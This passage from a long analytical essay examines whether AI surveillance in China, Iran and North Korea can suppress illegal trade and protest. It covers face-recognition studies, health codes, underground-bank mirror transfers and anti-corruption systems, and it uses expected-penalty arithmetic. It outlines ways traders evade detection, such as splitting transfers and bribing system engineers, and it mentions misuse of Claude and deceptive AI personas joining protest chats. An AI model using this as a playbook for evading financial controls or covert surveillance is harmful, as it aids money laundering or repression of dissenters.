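Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The bureau in Weiyuan county, in Gansu province, said its system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles to help deploy officers. Ryan and colleagues consider such uses fairly early-stage in the "city brains". Foreign models can be useful too. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disrupted a suspected China-based, government-aligned intelligence operation that had misused its Claude models.

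Some of the most ambitious systems may not have been built. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) examines patents for software to predict unrest. In December 2025 a police academy in Fujian proposed combining cameras, sound sensors and official reports to warn of protests as they form. A university in Chongqing designed a system to watch petitioners, people who bring grievances to the authorities. It rates them as high risk if, for example, they have had no steady job for over a year. A petitioner who lived from unlicensed trade might well meet that criterion, so the system could flag him without detecting any sales.

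Several of these designs depend on "grid workers", who are typically paid to watch a neighbourhood and report through an app. Their role resembles that of North Korea's *inminban*. It is uncertain how many of the systems will come into use.

AI may make more difference in the prosecutor's office, where cases can stall because of understaffing or bribes. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who wants to drop a case that the software flags for prosecution must explain why and complete an approval form. This would have hindered the bribed prosecutors of Soviet Kyrgyzstan, though a corrupt official could still invent a reason or leave evidence out of the file.

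Anhui province says its software cuts the time prosecutors need to review a case by 50 to 70 percent. The system covers common offences such as theft and dangerous driving. If the figure is right, the same staff could review two to three times as many cases. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. Since nearly every defendant who reaches trial is convicted, faster review would raise P in the formula for offences that prosecutors now lack the time to pursue. The state would still have to pay for the extra prison places, unless it relied on fines.

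Cheap AI labour might also make very broad laws enforceable. China's new Ethnic Unity Law forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad.

### Face recognition and protest

The best statistical evidence that AI monitoring works is about protest, not trade. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of face recognition. They took the episodes from a database of news reports, which covers demands and threats as well as street protests, and the purchases from nearly three million government contracts.

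When unrest in a prefecture (a subdivision of a province) was one standard deviation higher, police purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Most of the increase came after the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it.

A local economic change could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the researchers used local thunder, rain and visibility, which helped predict whether a prefecture had unrest when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Using only this weather-driven part of the unrest, they estimated an effect of about 0.35 to 0.38. The estimate is somewhat sensitive to how the method randomly splits the data, and the median across 100 splits was only 0.24.

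It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy more where they have had trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. With an average stock of police AI, a one standard deviation increase in weather favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half, but cameras alone did not reduce it.

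AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. This makes it less likely that the places buying police AI were simply better governed. But police did not buy the software at random. The main estimate also narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, although it meets it once the researchers control for population. The researchers do not claim that China is stable mainly because of AI.

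Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. So AI seems to have replaced some patrols, which would make enforcement cheaper.

We can't infer from these results how much AI reduces illegal trade. A street protester has to appear in public, where a camera can film her face, but a currency dealer can work from home.

### Health codes and the protests of 2022

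During the pandemic, China's government let software restrict people directly. Everyone had a green, yellow or red health code on their phone, and the colour could determine whether they could travel, enter a public place or leave home. Anastasopoulos and Lian write in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that some people's codes turned red and they had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

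The codes combined detection and punishment in one step, without requiring a police officer's decision or a court conviction. The state could therefore restrict a million people almost as easily as one, as long as somebody checked the phones at stations and doors.

In 2022, depositors at rural banks in Henan province were trying to withdraw their money after a corruption scandal, and some wanted to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them. The depositors were not a health risk, but the phone checks enforced false codes just as they did accurate ones. An official who can turn a code red for his own convenience could presumably also turn one green for a bribe. Automating a punishment therefore removes some opportunities for bribery but gives more power to whoever controls the data.

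The codes also made people angry, and surveillance did not stop them from showing it. In October 2022 banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In November people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper in the White Paper protests. On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the covid rules. The economy and the local authorities were also under heavy strain by then, so it is hard to say how much the protests contributed.

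Surveillance was more useful to the police after the protests. Ryan and colleagues report that the authorities traced even protesters who had covered their faces and had never dealt with the police, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. China's police could wait until the crowd had gone home and deal with its members one at a time, whereas the police in Leipzig in 1989 had to decide whether to confront 70,000 people at once.

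### Underground banks

China limits how much foreign currency its citizens can buy each year, so people who want to move more abroad often use underground banks. The basic method is a mirror transfer, in which no money crosses the border. Suppose a woman in Guangzhou wants 100,000 US dollars in Hong Kong. She pays 700,000 yuan, plus a fee, to a company in Guangdong that the bank controls, and the bank's partner in Hong Kong pays her 100,000 dollars from money he already has there.

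Bank records accurately show both payments. But neither record shows that one payment was made in return for the other, and the mainland bank can't see what happened in Hong Kong. Real-name rules help only if the name is informative, and the account may be in the name of a shell company. The Soviet state bank had the same problem with Pavlenko's accounts.

In May 2026 police broke up a network that operated across the border between mainland China and Hong Kong, arresting more than 170 people and seizing property worth about 170 million Hong Kong dollars. According to Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, the network used shell companies on both sides and combined mirror transfers with sham trade, cryptocurrency, and smuggled cash and gold. Digital records helped expose it when Hong Kong police noticed unusual cross-border flows in some bank accounts in September 2025. But the police needed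 help from the mainland, and the arrests came eight months later.

A Shanghai network relied more heavily on cryptocurrency. According to People's Daily (2026), customers paid yuan into accounts that the group controlled. The group used the yuan to buy cryptocurrency, sold it abroad for foreign currency and deposited the proceeds in the customers' foreign accounts. A Chinese bank would have seen only the first payment. The group handled nearly 20 billion yuan, or roughly a billion a month, from its start in August 2024 until the arrests began in April 2026.

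Police discovered the Shanghai group in January 2026, after it had been in business for about 17 months, when officers patrolling the internet saw someone advertising currency exchange. Underground banks have to find customers, and language models could make their advertisements much easier for police to spot. Dealers who rely on personal introductions, as people did with Soviet blat, would be harder to find.

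Sham trade is hard to detect for a different reason: the false invoices are mixed in with a vast number of genuine ones. A company can move money abroad by paying a million dollars for goods worth 200,000. National Business Daily (2026) reports that Chinese banks handled 9.2 trillion dollars of cross-border receipts and payments for clients in the first half of 2026. The million-dollar payment would be about one nine-millionth of that.

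The government has chosen to speed up trade rather than have banks examine more of these invoices. Banks now process payments for 53,000 trusted companies without checking the documents each time. More than $580 billion moved this way in the first half of 2026. The foreign-exchange regulator relies more on monitoring and later checks, and it is exploring AI to identify risks more precisely.

### What the official numbers show

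Official figures on underground banking are plentiful but inconsistent. The oldest in the table below comes from Fortune (2016). The 2024 figures come from Shine's *China busts over 100 underground banks involving 80 billion yuan* and Xinhua's *Chinese police cracks 78,000 economic criminal cases in 2024* (2025). The 2025 figures come from Yang's *Illegal fintech activities worth 30b yuan weeded out* (2025) and China Daily's *China's procuratorial authorities intensify crackdown on economic and financial crimes in 2025* (2026).

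| Period | What officials counted | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, to October | Illegal transactions through underground banks | 56 cases | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2024, from May | Underground banks closed in one campaign | Over 100 banks | Over 80 billion yuan |
| 2024 | Cases involving offshore companies and underground banks | Over 3,000 cases | – |
| June–November 2025 | Illegal finance of all kinds, in 17 provinces and cities | Over 1,500 cases | Nearly 30 billion yuan |
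| 2025 | People charged with laundering through channels such as cryptocurrency and underground banks | 3,259 people | – |
| First half of 2026 | Foreign-exchange violations, including underground banking | Over 300 cases | Over 400 million yuan in penalties |

The 1 trillion yuan figure covers most of a year, while the 80 billion yuan figure covers a single campaign. Both also depend on how hard the authorities looked, so the difference between them is not evidence that the trade declined. The figures show that the trade continued through a decade in which China greatly expanded its surveillance. The Shanghai group alone handled about a quarter as much money as the hundred-odd banks in the 2024 campaign.

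Nobody can calculate the chance of detection from these figures, because they include only the cases the authorities found. Most customers probably face little risk of punishment. The police announced 19 arrests in the Shanghai case, but the group carried out about 20,000 exchanges if the average one was worth a million yuan, which is only a guess.

### Gambling and official data

The evidence on illegal gambling is thinner and comes mostly from the banks that serve it. The Guangdong–Hong Kong network moved money for gambling and fraud. In the 2024 campaign, police from the mainland and Macao, where casinos are legal, carried out five joint raids and arrested 846 people. The alleged crimes ranged from fraud to illegal detention, so the number does not show how many were involved in gambling.

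A gambler could use a mirror transfer to pay yuan into a dealer's account on the mainland and collect cash near the casino. His payment record would show only a transfer to a stranger.

Surveillance may also create a black market in the data it collects. A clerk who can look up anyone's address, travel or phone number could sell that information to a debt collector or a jealous husband. Unlike an underground bank, this business would need an insider, and every new database would give more insiders something to sell. The table does not count such sales separately, so it cannot show how common they are.

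### Iran

Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras after the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022. The cameras were meant to detect women who broke the dress code, which requires them to cover their hair and bodies. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that even before 2026, the cameras were failing to end the defiance, as women kept asserting their rights in public.

A woman who walks down a main street with her hair uncovered isn't hiding anything. Cameras can help the state identify her, but it must still punish her and everyone who follows her example. The most likely explanation for the cameras' failure is that too many women broke a rule they rejected. This is an inference, and confirming it would require figures on fines and arrests.

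In January 2026 millions of people joined protests across all of Iran's 31 provinces, the largest since 1979. The government put down the uprising by mass killing, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who argue more generally that prediction errors limit AI repression, write that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand". They cite no source for this figure, so it is better treated as a possible upper range than as a count, though even a tenth of it would be a huge massacre. Cameras had not prevented the uprising. The government survived because it had men willing to shoot, which East Germany's leaders could not count on in October 1989.

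### Why illegal exchange survives

Concealment is the best-supported explanation for why China's underground banks survive. The state can see most of the payments but often can't tell what they are for, and part of each deal takes place abroad or in cryptocurrency. The bankers still hide less than someone making a cash sale in a North Korean kitchen, and the state could uncover more by analyzing linked records better.

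The large number of offenders best explains the defiance in Iran. Large numbers may also protect the customers of underground banks. The police seem to concentrate on the dealers, who are fewer and easier to justify pursuing.

There is very little evidence on bribery. Xinhua and People's Daily describe successful investigations and mention no officials who protected the dealers. There may still have been some, since Soviet newspapers rarely mentioned convicted policemen either.

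Repeated campaigns and mass arrests suggest that China's leaders do not find underground banking useful. But they want legal trade to move quickly, and the lighter checks on trusted companies may help hide some illegal transfers. There are no equivalents of the Soviet household surveys for smaller illegal trade, such as unlicensed stalls and undeclared repairs, so it is unclear whether AI monitoring has reduced it.

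## Which gaps AI would close

The table compares the reasons the illegal trade survived in each case. "Main" means the evidence shows that a reason was central, and "partial" means the reason helped.

| Case | Unseen | Officials bribed | Too many to punish | Useful to the rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime Britain | Main | No evidence | Main | Minor |
| Occupied France | Partial | Unclear | Main | Main |
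| Warsaw ghetto | Partial | Main | No | Minor |
| Pavlenko's company | Main | Partial | Minor | No |
| Soviet second economy | Partial | Partial | Main | Main |
| East Germany | Partial | Unclear | Main | Main |
| North Korea to 2019 | Minor | Main | Main | Main |
| North Korea since 2020 | Partial | Unclear | Partial | Partial |
| China's underground banks | Main | Unclear | Partial | No sign |

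Better surveillance alone would have done the most damage to the British coupon trade, Pavlenko's company and China's underground banks. In most of the other cases, the authorities already knew about much of the trade, and it survived mainly for reasons other than secrecy. The cases vary widely in size, from a single company to the whole Soviet Union over more than thirty years, so counting them doesn't tell us how much hidden trade AI could stop.

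### Trade that the state cannot see

AI makes it much cheaper to watch people. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, points out that nobody has to pay software to monitor text messages, whereas the Stasi needed a great many officers and informants. The saving matters even in a state that already taps telephones. Williams and Slavney report that when two companies were planning North Korea's first 3G network in 2008, they discussed a system that could monitor up to 2,500 targets and 300 calls at once. Some North Koreans believe that agents start listening after about five minutes, so they hang up and call back, which would not work against software that transcribed every call.

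Nolan (2025) describes a North Korean smartphone, smuggled out in late 2024, that records screenshots for officials to review. If a million phones each recorded 50 screenshots a day, officials could not look through all 50 million, but software could search them for price lists or sacks of rice.

AI might also replace some informants. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, describes a hypothetical scenario in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that spend months building up a posting history before joining protesters' private chat groups. The same method could work on groups where people sell dollars.

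AI might expose even some blat, the Soviet exchange of favors. A Soviet inspector who wanted to connect a coat with a doctor's appointment six months later had to know that two women were friends. An inspector today could learn this from phone records, and software could search for pairs of friends who keep obtaining scarce things for each other. It would also flag many friends who had bought a coat and seen a doctor without trading favors.

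The best argument on the other side is that AI can only analyse what a camera, phone or bank has recorded. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) predicts that AI will track everything people do in public and much of what they do in private, but makes an exception for cash spending. A cash sale in a kitchen leaves nothing to analyse if neither the buyer nor the seller has a phone with them. The police might still notice a gap in the records, for example if a family has no recorded food purchases for a month but isn't hungry. They would then know that the family had a hidden supplier, but not who it was.

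In the worked example from the first section, a trader stood to gain 100. The state saw half of all trades, officials acted on 30 percent of what they saw, and 40 percent of those actions ended in a penalty of 1,000, so the expected penalty was 60. If AI raises D from 0.5 to 1, the expected penalty doubles to 120 and she stops trading. Any detection rate above about 83 percent would be enough to stop her.

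The risk a trader thinks she is running is what deters her. One North Korean surveyed by Williams and Slavney said, "I don't know [about] surveillance technology, but I know it's working." Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments get a lot of obedience because people have exaggerated ideas of what AI can do, and lose it once people see the system fail. If so, exaggeration should work less well on traders than on dissidents, because a woman who sells rice every week regularly finds out whether anyone has come for her, while someone who has never dared to protest has no such experience to learn from. But Williams and Slavney think many North Koreans underestimate digital surveillance, and that the police will catch a lot of them before they learn better.

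### Officials who take bribes

Perfect detection stopped the trader only because officials still acted on 30 percent of what they saw. They might act on a smaller share, because an official who sees twice as many illegal trades has twice as many chances to take a bribe to ignore one. If bribery lowers A from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected penalty drops to 80, which is less than the gain, and the trade resumes.

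She also has to pay the bribes out of the 20 she has left after the expected penalty of 80. If the other four officials in five all take a bribe, she can afford to pay each of them up to 25. Surveillance can raise the price of bribes even when it doesn't stop them. A guest columnist for Daily NK notes that North Korean security agents live on bribes and pass part of the money to their superiors, so both have reason to work together to get round the cameras. The columnist suspects that cameras may just add the person watching the footage to the list of people to pay. In the example, though, if that extra share pushed the bribe above 25, the trade would stop even though no official had become less corrupt.

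In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) distinguishes between an autocrat using AI to watch unreliable officials more closely and using it to replace them.

China has tried watching its officials with a system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases. According to Futurism's *Did it work too well?*, it could detect a suspicious bank transfer or a new car in the name of an official's relative. Chen reports in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* that it helped catch 8,721 officials, although the government had restricted it to 30 counties and cities. That is about 290 officials per place. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019. One researcher on the project thought officials were uncomfortable with new technology. Gunitsky thinks it probably caught more people than local governments could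 tolerate, which seems more likely.

NDTV's *China Enlists AI To Sniff Out Corruption In Public Bidding* reports that eight national agencies have since issued guidelines for using AI to find rigged bids. Local officials will probably find it harder to abandon a system that Beijing has ordered them to use. In Zhejiang province, investigators detained an administrator of state property in January 2025 after AI flagged several tenders. He had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan to pass on to the people judging the bids, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. State television chose to publicise this case, so it shows that the method can work but doesn't show how often it does.

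The same tools could catch officials who disobey out of kindness, such as a policeman who lets a hungry woman keep her corn and takes nothing in return. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses partly because politicians can't fully see what they do, and that AI is changing this by merging records that used to sit in separate systems.

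Replacing officials would make a much bigger difference. If machines punished every trade they detected, A would be 1 and the expected penalty would be 400, four times the gain. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) says that today's surveillance systems already make automated decisions with "no human in the loop". However, an official who used Zero Trust said that humans always made the final decision. The new bidding tools are also meant to give investigators leads, so both systems leave somebody to bribe.

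According to the Daily NK column, the authorities in North Korea's South Hamgyong province installed face-recognition cameras at several railway stations in April 2021, replacing the officials who checked travel papers. All of the cameras in the province later broke down, though at least three were still working in Pyongyang. Repairs would probably have needed Chinese parts. The inspectors presumably returned and started taking bribes again.

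Even a working system needs engineers, and Gunitsky points out that they can change what it flags without the ruler noticing. A rice seller has no way to reach these engineers, but a currency network that moves a billion yuan a month could pay one very well, and a single software change could protect all its accounts. Automation might therefore remove protection for small traders but not for big operators.

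### Rare dissidents and false alarms

All this assumes that the system flags the right people. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it often won't, because of what they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", which better AI cannot remove. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police pursue many innocent people, who become angry and learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe. If it is high, the police miss real opponents.

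The dilemma is worst when the base rate, the share of people who do the thing the state is looking for, is very low. Suppose a city of a million people contains 100 dissidents, and the police use a test that flags 99 percent of dissidents and clears 99 percent of everyone else. The test flags 99 dissidents, but it also flags 9,999 innocent people, who are false positives. Only about one in a hundred of the 10,098 people flagged is a dissident. A higher threshold might cut the false positives to 1,000 but catch only 70 dissidents.

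Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic" is too strong. Suppose the police run a second, equally accurate test on everyone the first one flagged. If the two tests err independently, the second clears 99 percent of the innocent people and leaves about 98 dissidents and 100 innocents, so about half the people still flagged are dissidents. A third such test would leave about 97 dissidents and one innocent person.

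But the errors may not be independent. For example, software might flag a man because he lives above a dissident and their phones are always close together. A second program that reads the same phone data will flag him again, however sophisticated it is. If just a tenth of the false alarms have shared causes like this, about 1,090 innocent people would still be flagged after the second check, or eleven for every dissident. More computing power wouldn't help much, but a different kind of evidence would. A neighbour knows that the two men have never spoken, which is one reason for a police state with good software to keep its informants.

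Anastasopoulos and Lian also say that checking alerts by hand creates a bottleneck, but how serious it is depends on the size of the secret police. In 1987 the Stasi carried out about 400,000 vetting investigations, or about 24,000 per million people. At that per-capita rate, a list of 10,098 names would have taken less than half a year to check, though some of the Stasi's investigations may have been superficial. The bottleneck becomes more serious if the software rescans everyone each month and produces mostly new names.

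A ruler might also decide to punish everyone on the list, which would be monstrous but would still deter dissidents. A dissident would face a 99 percent chance of punishment and an innocent person a 1 percent chance, so staying out of politics would still be much safer. The ruler would also anger 9,999 innocent people and their families. The Chinese government seems to have accepted such anger in Xinjiang, where police had orders to follow the platform's flags without question. So false alarms make mass repression crueller and anger more people, and they may help to provoke revolt, but they don't make it impossible.

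### Common traders and full prisons

When the test looks for hidden trade, most of the people it flags are guilty, because traders are common. Suppose 300,000 of the million people trade illegally, which is well below the share in North Korea. The same test catches 297,000 of them and wrongly flags 7,000 of the 700,000 who don't trade, so about 98 percent of the names on the list are right. The test is as accurate as before, but the base rate has risen from 0.01 percent to 30 percent.

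The calibration dilemma has nearly disappeared, but the state now has to find a way to punish 297,000 people. If it imprisoned them all, it would lose almost a third of the city, including many of the people who supplied food to the rest.

The expected penalty reaches 400 only if the courts can keep up with the extra cases. In the original example, they punished 60 people for every 1,000 trades. Suppose machines now detect and report all 1,000, but the courts and prisons still have room for only 60 offenders. P falls to 0.06, and the expected penalty is 1 × 1 × 0.06 × 1,000, or 60. That is the same as in the original example, so the extra surveillance has only added to the courts' backlog.

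Still, large numbers protect traders less than this suggests, because the state doesn't have to threaten everyone at once. It could announce that it will deal with 150 of the 1,000 traders first. It has room to punish 60 people, so each of the 150 faces a 40 percent chance of punishment and an expected penalty of 400. If they believe the threat, they stop, and the state can turn to the next 150 with most of its prison places still free. Once fewer than 600 people are still trading, even a threat spread evenly over all of them carries an expected penalty of more than 100 each, so the rest should stop too.

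Good surveillance makes such a plan more credible, because nobody in the first group can expect to hide and the state can tell if anyone starts again. Some North Korean wholesalers left town until the 2026 campaign had passed. Leaving would help them less against a state with a permanent record of what they had sold.

But prices would rise as traders dropped out, and so would the gain for those who stayed. If the gain from a sale went above 400, the threat would fail even against a group of 150. This could happen quite easily with food, so the plan looks more promising against clothing coupons than against smuggled bread.

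### Automatic fines and frozen accounts

A state could avoid most of the cost of punishment by letting software collect fines. Schneier on Security compares future AI surveillance to speed cameras that can enforce any rule, with the fine arriving at once instead of weeks later by post. If the state could detect and fine every illegal trade, D, A and P would all be 1, and a fine of 101 would deter someone who stood to gain 100. The state wouldn't need prisons, and it could give up the enormous penalties governments have used to offset a low chance of capture.

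This is the strongest case that AI could overcome the problem of numbers. As far as the evidence here shows, no country has yet done it to illegal trade on a national scale. China's health codes are the nearest precedent for automatic punishment of a whole population, and they still needed people to check phones at doors.

A fine works only if the state can reach the offender's money. A North Korean trader may have an empty bank account and a bundle of yuan under the floor. Someone has to come and search for the yuan, and that person can be bribed. If the offender has no money anywhere, the state has to go back to prison or hunger as the penalty.

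Freezing her account would stop her from buying legally as well as illegally. She would then have to use cash, barter or borrow a friend's account, so the punishment might create new customers for the trade it was supposed to stop. It would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. If each of the 297,000 traders supported one other person, freezing their accounts would cut off nearly 600,000 people in a city of a million, and legal shops would lose most of their customers that week.

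Mistakes would also add up. In a city with 700,000 people who don't trade, a test that wrongly flags 7,000 of them a month would lead to 84,000 unjust fines a year. The state could let officials hear appeals, but traders could bribe those officials. If it refused all appeals, honest people would have less reason to stay honest.

Public shaming is another penalty that takes little effort to impose. Schneier on Security describes Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a major junction, and a large screen showed his face, name and ID number with a message that he was untrustworthy. This may well frighten debtors, but it seems less likely to deter an offence that three neighbours in ten also commit, especially if they think the rule is unfair, as the French did under Vichy.

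Automatic fines would probably work best on people who buy illegally for convenience and have bank accounts, legal jobs and something to lose. They would work worst on the very poor.

### False data and evasion

Officials can corrupt the data even if they no longer decide whom to punish. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials will suppress alerts if their careers depend on order and inflate them if their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also have reason to exaggerate its accuracy. Leaders then receive false figures that look more scientific than the old ones.

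AI could also expose some lies. In 1960 Soviet officials certified apartment blocks that had no roofs. A satellite image would have shown the missing roofs, and Zero Trust did use satellite data. But the party found out without one, and local leaders defended the men responsible. AI will help leaders who want the truth more than leaders who, like Honecker, would punish people for telling it.

Repression can also make the data worse. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which frightened people change their behaviour and so make their data less useful for training AI. This seems truer of opinions than of trade. People can praise the leader without meaning it, but a wholesaler moving ten tonnes of rice still needs a vehicle, a road and a place to store it. Cameras over the roads out of Pyongyang may already record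 number plates, according to Williams and Slavney. A method that North Korean researchers published in 2020 read plates with 96.1 percent accuracy, so on a road with 10,000 vehicles a day it would misread about 390.

Traders would adapt as well. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If software flags transfers above a certain sum, people will split them up. If it starts detecting split transfers, they may send cash by bicycle. Each change takes time and money, so even unsuccessful surveillance makes trading somewhat more expensive, as a tax would.

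How much a trader must hide depends heavily on who enforces the law. If human officials act on 30 percent of what they see, the trader in the example is safe enough if she hides about one trade in six. If machines act on everything they detect, she has to hide more than three in four. A method that works well against cameras and bribable policemen could therefore fail badly once machines replace the policemen.

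### A state that still needs the trade

None of this helps a government that depends on the black-market trade. TechRadar's *AI and the Future of Law Enforcement* describes incomplete enforcement as a buffer between the law and real life that leaves room for informal economies where people can't afford to obey every rule. A Soviet factory that needed illegal parts to meet its target would still have needed them if software had recorded every purchase.

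AI might make illegal trade less necessary, for instance by helping planners spot shortages early. But the Stasi described East Germany's shortages quite accurately, and the country's leaders could not or would not fix them. Even a planner who knew exactly how many cars people wanted would still have to get them built. Better forecasts also wouldn't remove the profit from resale if the state kept prices too low.

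More likely, the state would use AI to manage the trade. If it automatically fined a trader 50 on a sale that earned her 100, she would keep trading, and the fine would in effect be a tax, much like the stall fees in North Korea's licensed markets. The state could also exempt the factories and wholesalers it needed and punish the rest. Soviet officials used compromising material on managers in a similar way, but a record of every trade would give the state leverage over almost everyone who bought or sold anything.

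A government would have to know which trade it needed, and it might find out too late. Schneier on Security argues that same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana became legal only because a counterculture could experiment with them while they were illegal and show that morality could change. North Korea's markets also grew illegally before the government licensed them. If software had fined every seller during the famine, the government would have had to turn it off for food sales or let more people starve.

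## Whether hidden trade leads to open dissent

Most people who traded illegally in these cases wanted meat, boots or dollars and were not asking for a different government. Many relied on state factories and shops for their goods. When soldiers near Hoeryong took a woman's corn, she appealed to the ruling party. Soviet citizens traded illegally for decades before a mass movement against the government appeared in the late 1980s, and North Korea's markets have lasted about thirty years under the same ruling family.

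Hidden trade can still do political damage that traders don't intend. Some scholars think it slowly weakens a dictatorship's control, while others think it relieves discontent that might otherwise lead to open dissent.

### Erosion or safety valve

A communist state controls people largely through their jobs, since it is almost the only employer. A woman who lives off a market stall has less to fear from losing her official job, and she meets customers and suppliers outside her work unit. Haggard and Noland (2010), in *Political Attitudes under Repression*, give the example of small restaurants in North Korea, which are businesses but also give people somewhere to talk. A smuggler who brings in rice cookers can also bring in radios and South Korean films.

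Treml and Alexeev (1993), in *The second economy and the destabilizing effect of its growth*, make an economic version of the argument. They suggest that the illegal economy's rapid growth in the 1970s and 1980s destabilised the Soviet state economy and weakened central planning. Their evidence comes from state shops in Russia and Ukraine. People normally buy more when their incomes rise. If a 10 percent rise in income goes with an 8 percent rise in purchases of shoes, the income elasticity of demand for shoes is 0.8. Treml and Alexeev found that these elasticities, measured with legal income, had fallen strikingly for a number of goods. They concluded that people were earning more illegally and buying more on the black market, so official wages no longer predicted what they bought in state shops. But shortages in state shops could have had a similar effect, because people can't spend a pay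 rise on goods that aren't in stock.

The safety-valve view starts from how much rule-breaking the state tolerated. Gaddy (1991), in *The Labor Market and the Second Economy in the Soviet Union*, used the Berkeley-Duke emigrant survey to study "stealing time", or shopping, queueing or doing private work during official hours. Most of the 782 married men in his sample formally worked about 40 hours a week in their state jobs. After he subtracted the stolen time, most worked between 30 and 40. The regime condoned this too, as part of the bargain that Millar called the Little Deal. A man who thought his wage was too low could leave early and repair a neighbour's car, which was far safer than organising a strike.

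Hidden trade can also relieve pressure on the rulers. Shida notes that as long as the second economy makes up for the plan's defects, nobody needs to change the plan. Officials who live on bribes have a stake in the regime that gives them their posts. People who have spent years learning to get round a rule may see little point in demanding its repeal.

These views are compatible, since trade could keep a government comfortable for decades while making its economy harder to run. Harrison and Kim describe Grossman's version of this idea, which was that corruption might help the command economy function but also undermine its legitimacy. This implied that one would eventually drive out the other.

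### The Soviet collapse

Kim found no rise in the second economy's share of spending in Soviet household budgets, and therefore concludes that informal household activity does not account for the Soviet Union's collapse. Harrison and Kim similarly think that rising corruption probably did not cause the economic slowdown of the 1970s.

This is good but not decisive evidence against the erosion view, because the budgets missed underground factories. A trade of constant size could also do increasing harm, for example if each year of it further lowered people's respect for the law.

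The Soviet republics offer another rough test. The Baltic republics had relatively little informal activity, yet they led the way out of the Soviet Union. Central Asia had much more, and its leaders mostly wanted to preserve the union. Georgia and Armenia fit the erosion view better, since both had a great deal of informal trade and strong independence movements. National history probably mattered much more than the black market in all of these places.

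People may have learned mostly commercial skills from the second economy. HSE University's *The Informal Economy and Post-Soviet Transition* reports that republics with larger informal economies tended to adapt better to the free market after 1991. It also describes informal trade as both destabilising the formal economy and easing shortages.

The timing of the revolutions in Eastern Europe is harder to reconcile with slow erosion. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* describes marches in Hungary in the spring of 1989, an opposition victory in Poland's elections that summer, and the fall of the Berlin Wall on 9 November. Students in Prague began demonstrating just over a week later, and one-party rule in Czechoslovakia had ended by the end of the month. People in all these countries had been trading illegally for decades. If black markets had been weakening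 each government separately, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all of the governments to fall in the same year. Influences that crossed borders, such as the change in Soviet policy and the example of neighbouring countries, explain the timing much better.

Black markets may still have left the governments weaker when the shock came. But people easily settle on a favourite cause for 1989. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Poles and Catholics like to credit the Polish pope, while Germans and Hungarians credit the Hungarian communists who opened the border. Economists who spent their careers studying the second economy might likewise be tempted to credit it.

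### What North Korean refugees report

North Korea allows a more direct test because researchers have asked the same people about both their trading and their politics. In November 2008, Haggard and Noland surveyed 300 refugees living in South Korea. Only 4 percent had earned nothing from private business before they left, so there were hardly any non-traders to compare with the rest. But the researchers could compare people by how much they depended on the market.

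Refugees who had earned a larger share of their income from the market were more likely to say that people joked about the government and that the state was tightening its restrictions. Those who had followed foreign media thought worse of the regime. Both findings support the erosion view, but neither is evidence of open protest.

Haggard and Noland asked people who had left the country about increasingly dangerous activities there. The answers varied with when people had left, but in every period at most 45 percent said that people joked about the government, and fewer than 40 percent said that people complained about it. Among the most recent leavers, only 8 percent said that people spoke freely about Kim Jong-il, the leader at the time, and about as many said that anyone was organising against the government. Yet nearly 87 percent of the whole sample disagreed that the regime was improving.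 Most of these people had a very low opinion of their government but lived among neighbours who hardly dared to talk about it.

Perhaps most surprisingly, 28 to 29 percent of respondents said market traders were beginning to organise to protect their interests. Traders who can agree to resist a new fee might one day agree on something more ambitious. But this share was about the same in every period, so the survey gives no sign that such cooperation was spreading.

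The cause of the link between trade and discontent is also unclear. The two researchers' book, quoted by the Acton Institute, calls the pattern a "market syndrome", in which traders were arrested more often, followed more foreign news and held more negative views. According to Newswise's *North Korean Refugees Highly Skeptical of Government Support Unification with South*, people who took part in the market were 50 percent more likely to be arrested. Perhaps people who already disliked the regime were readier to trade, or perhaps traders heard things at the market that changed their minds.

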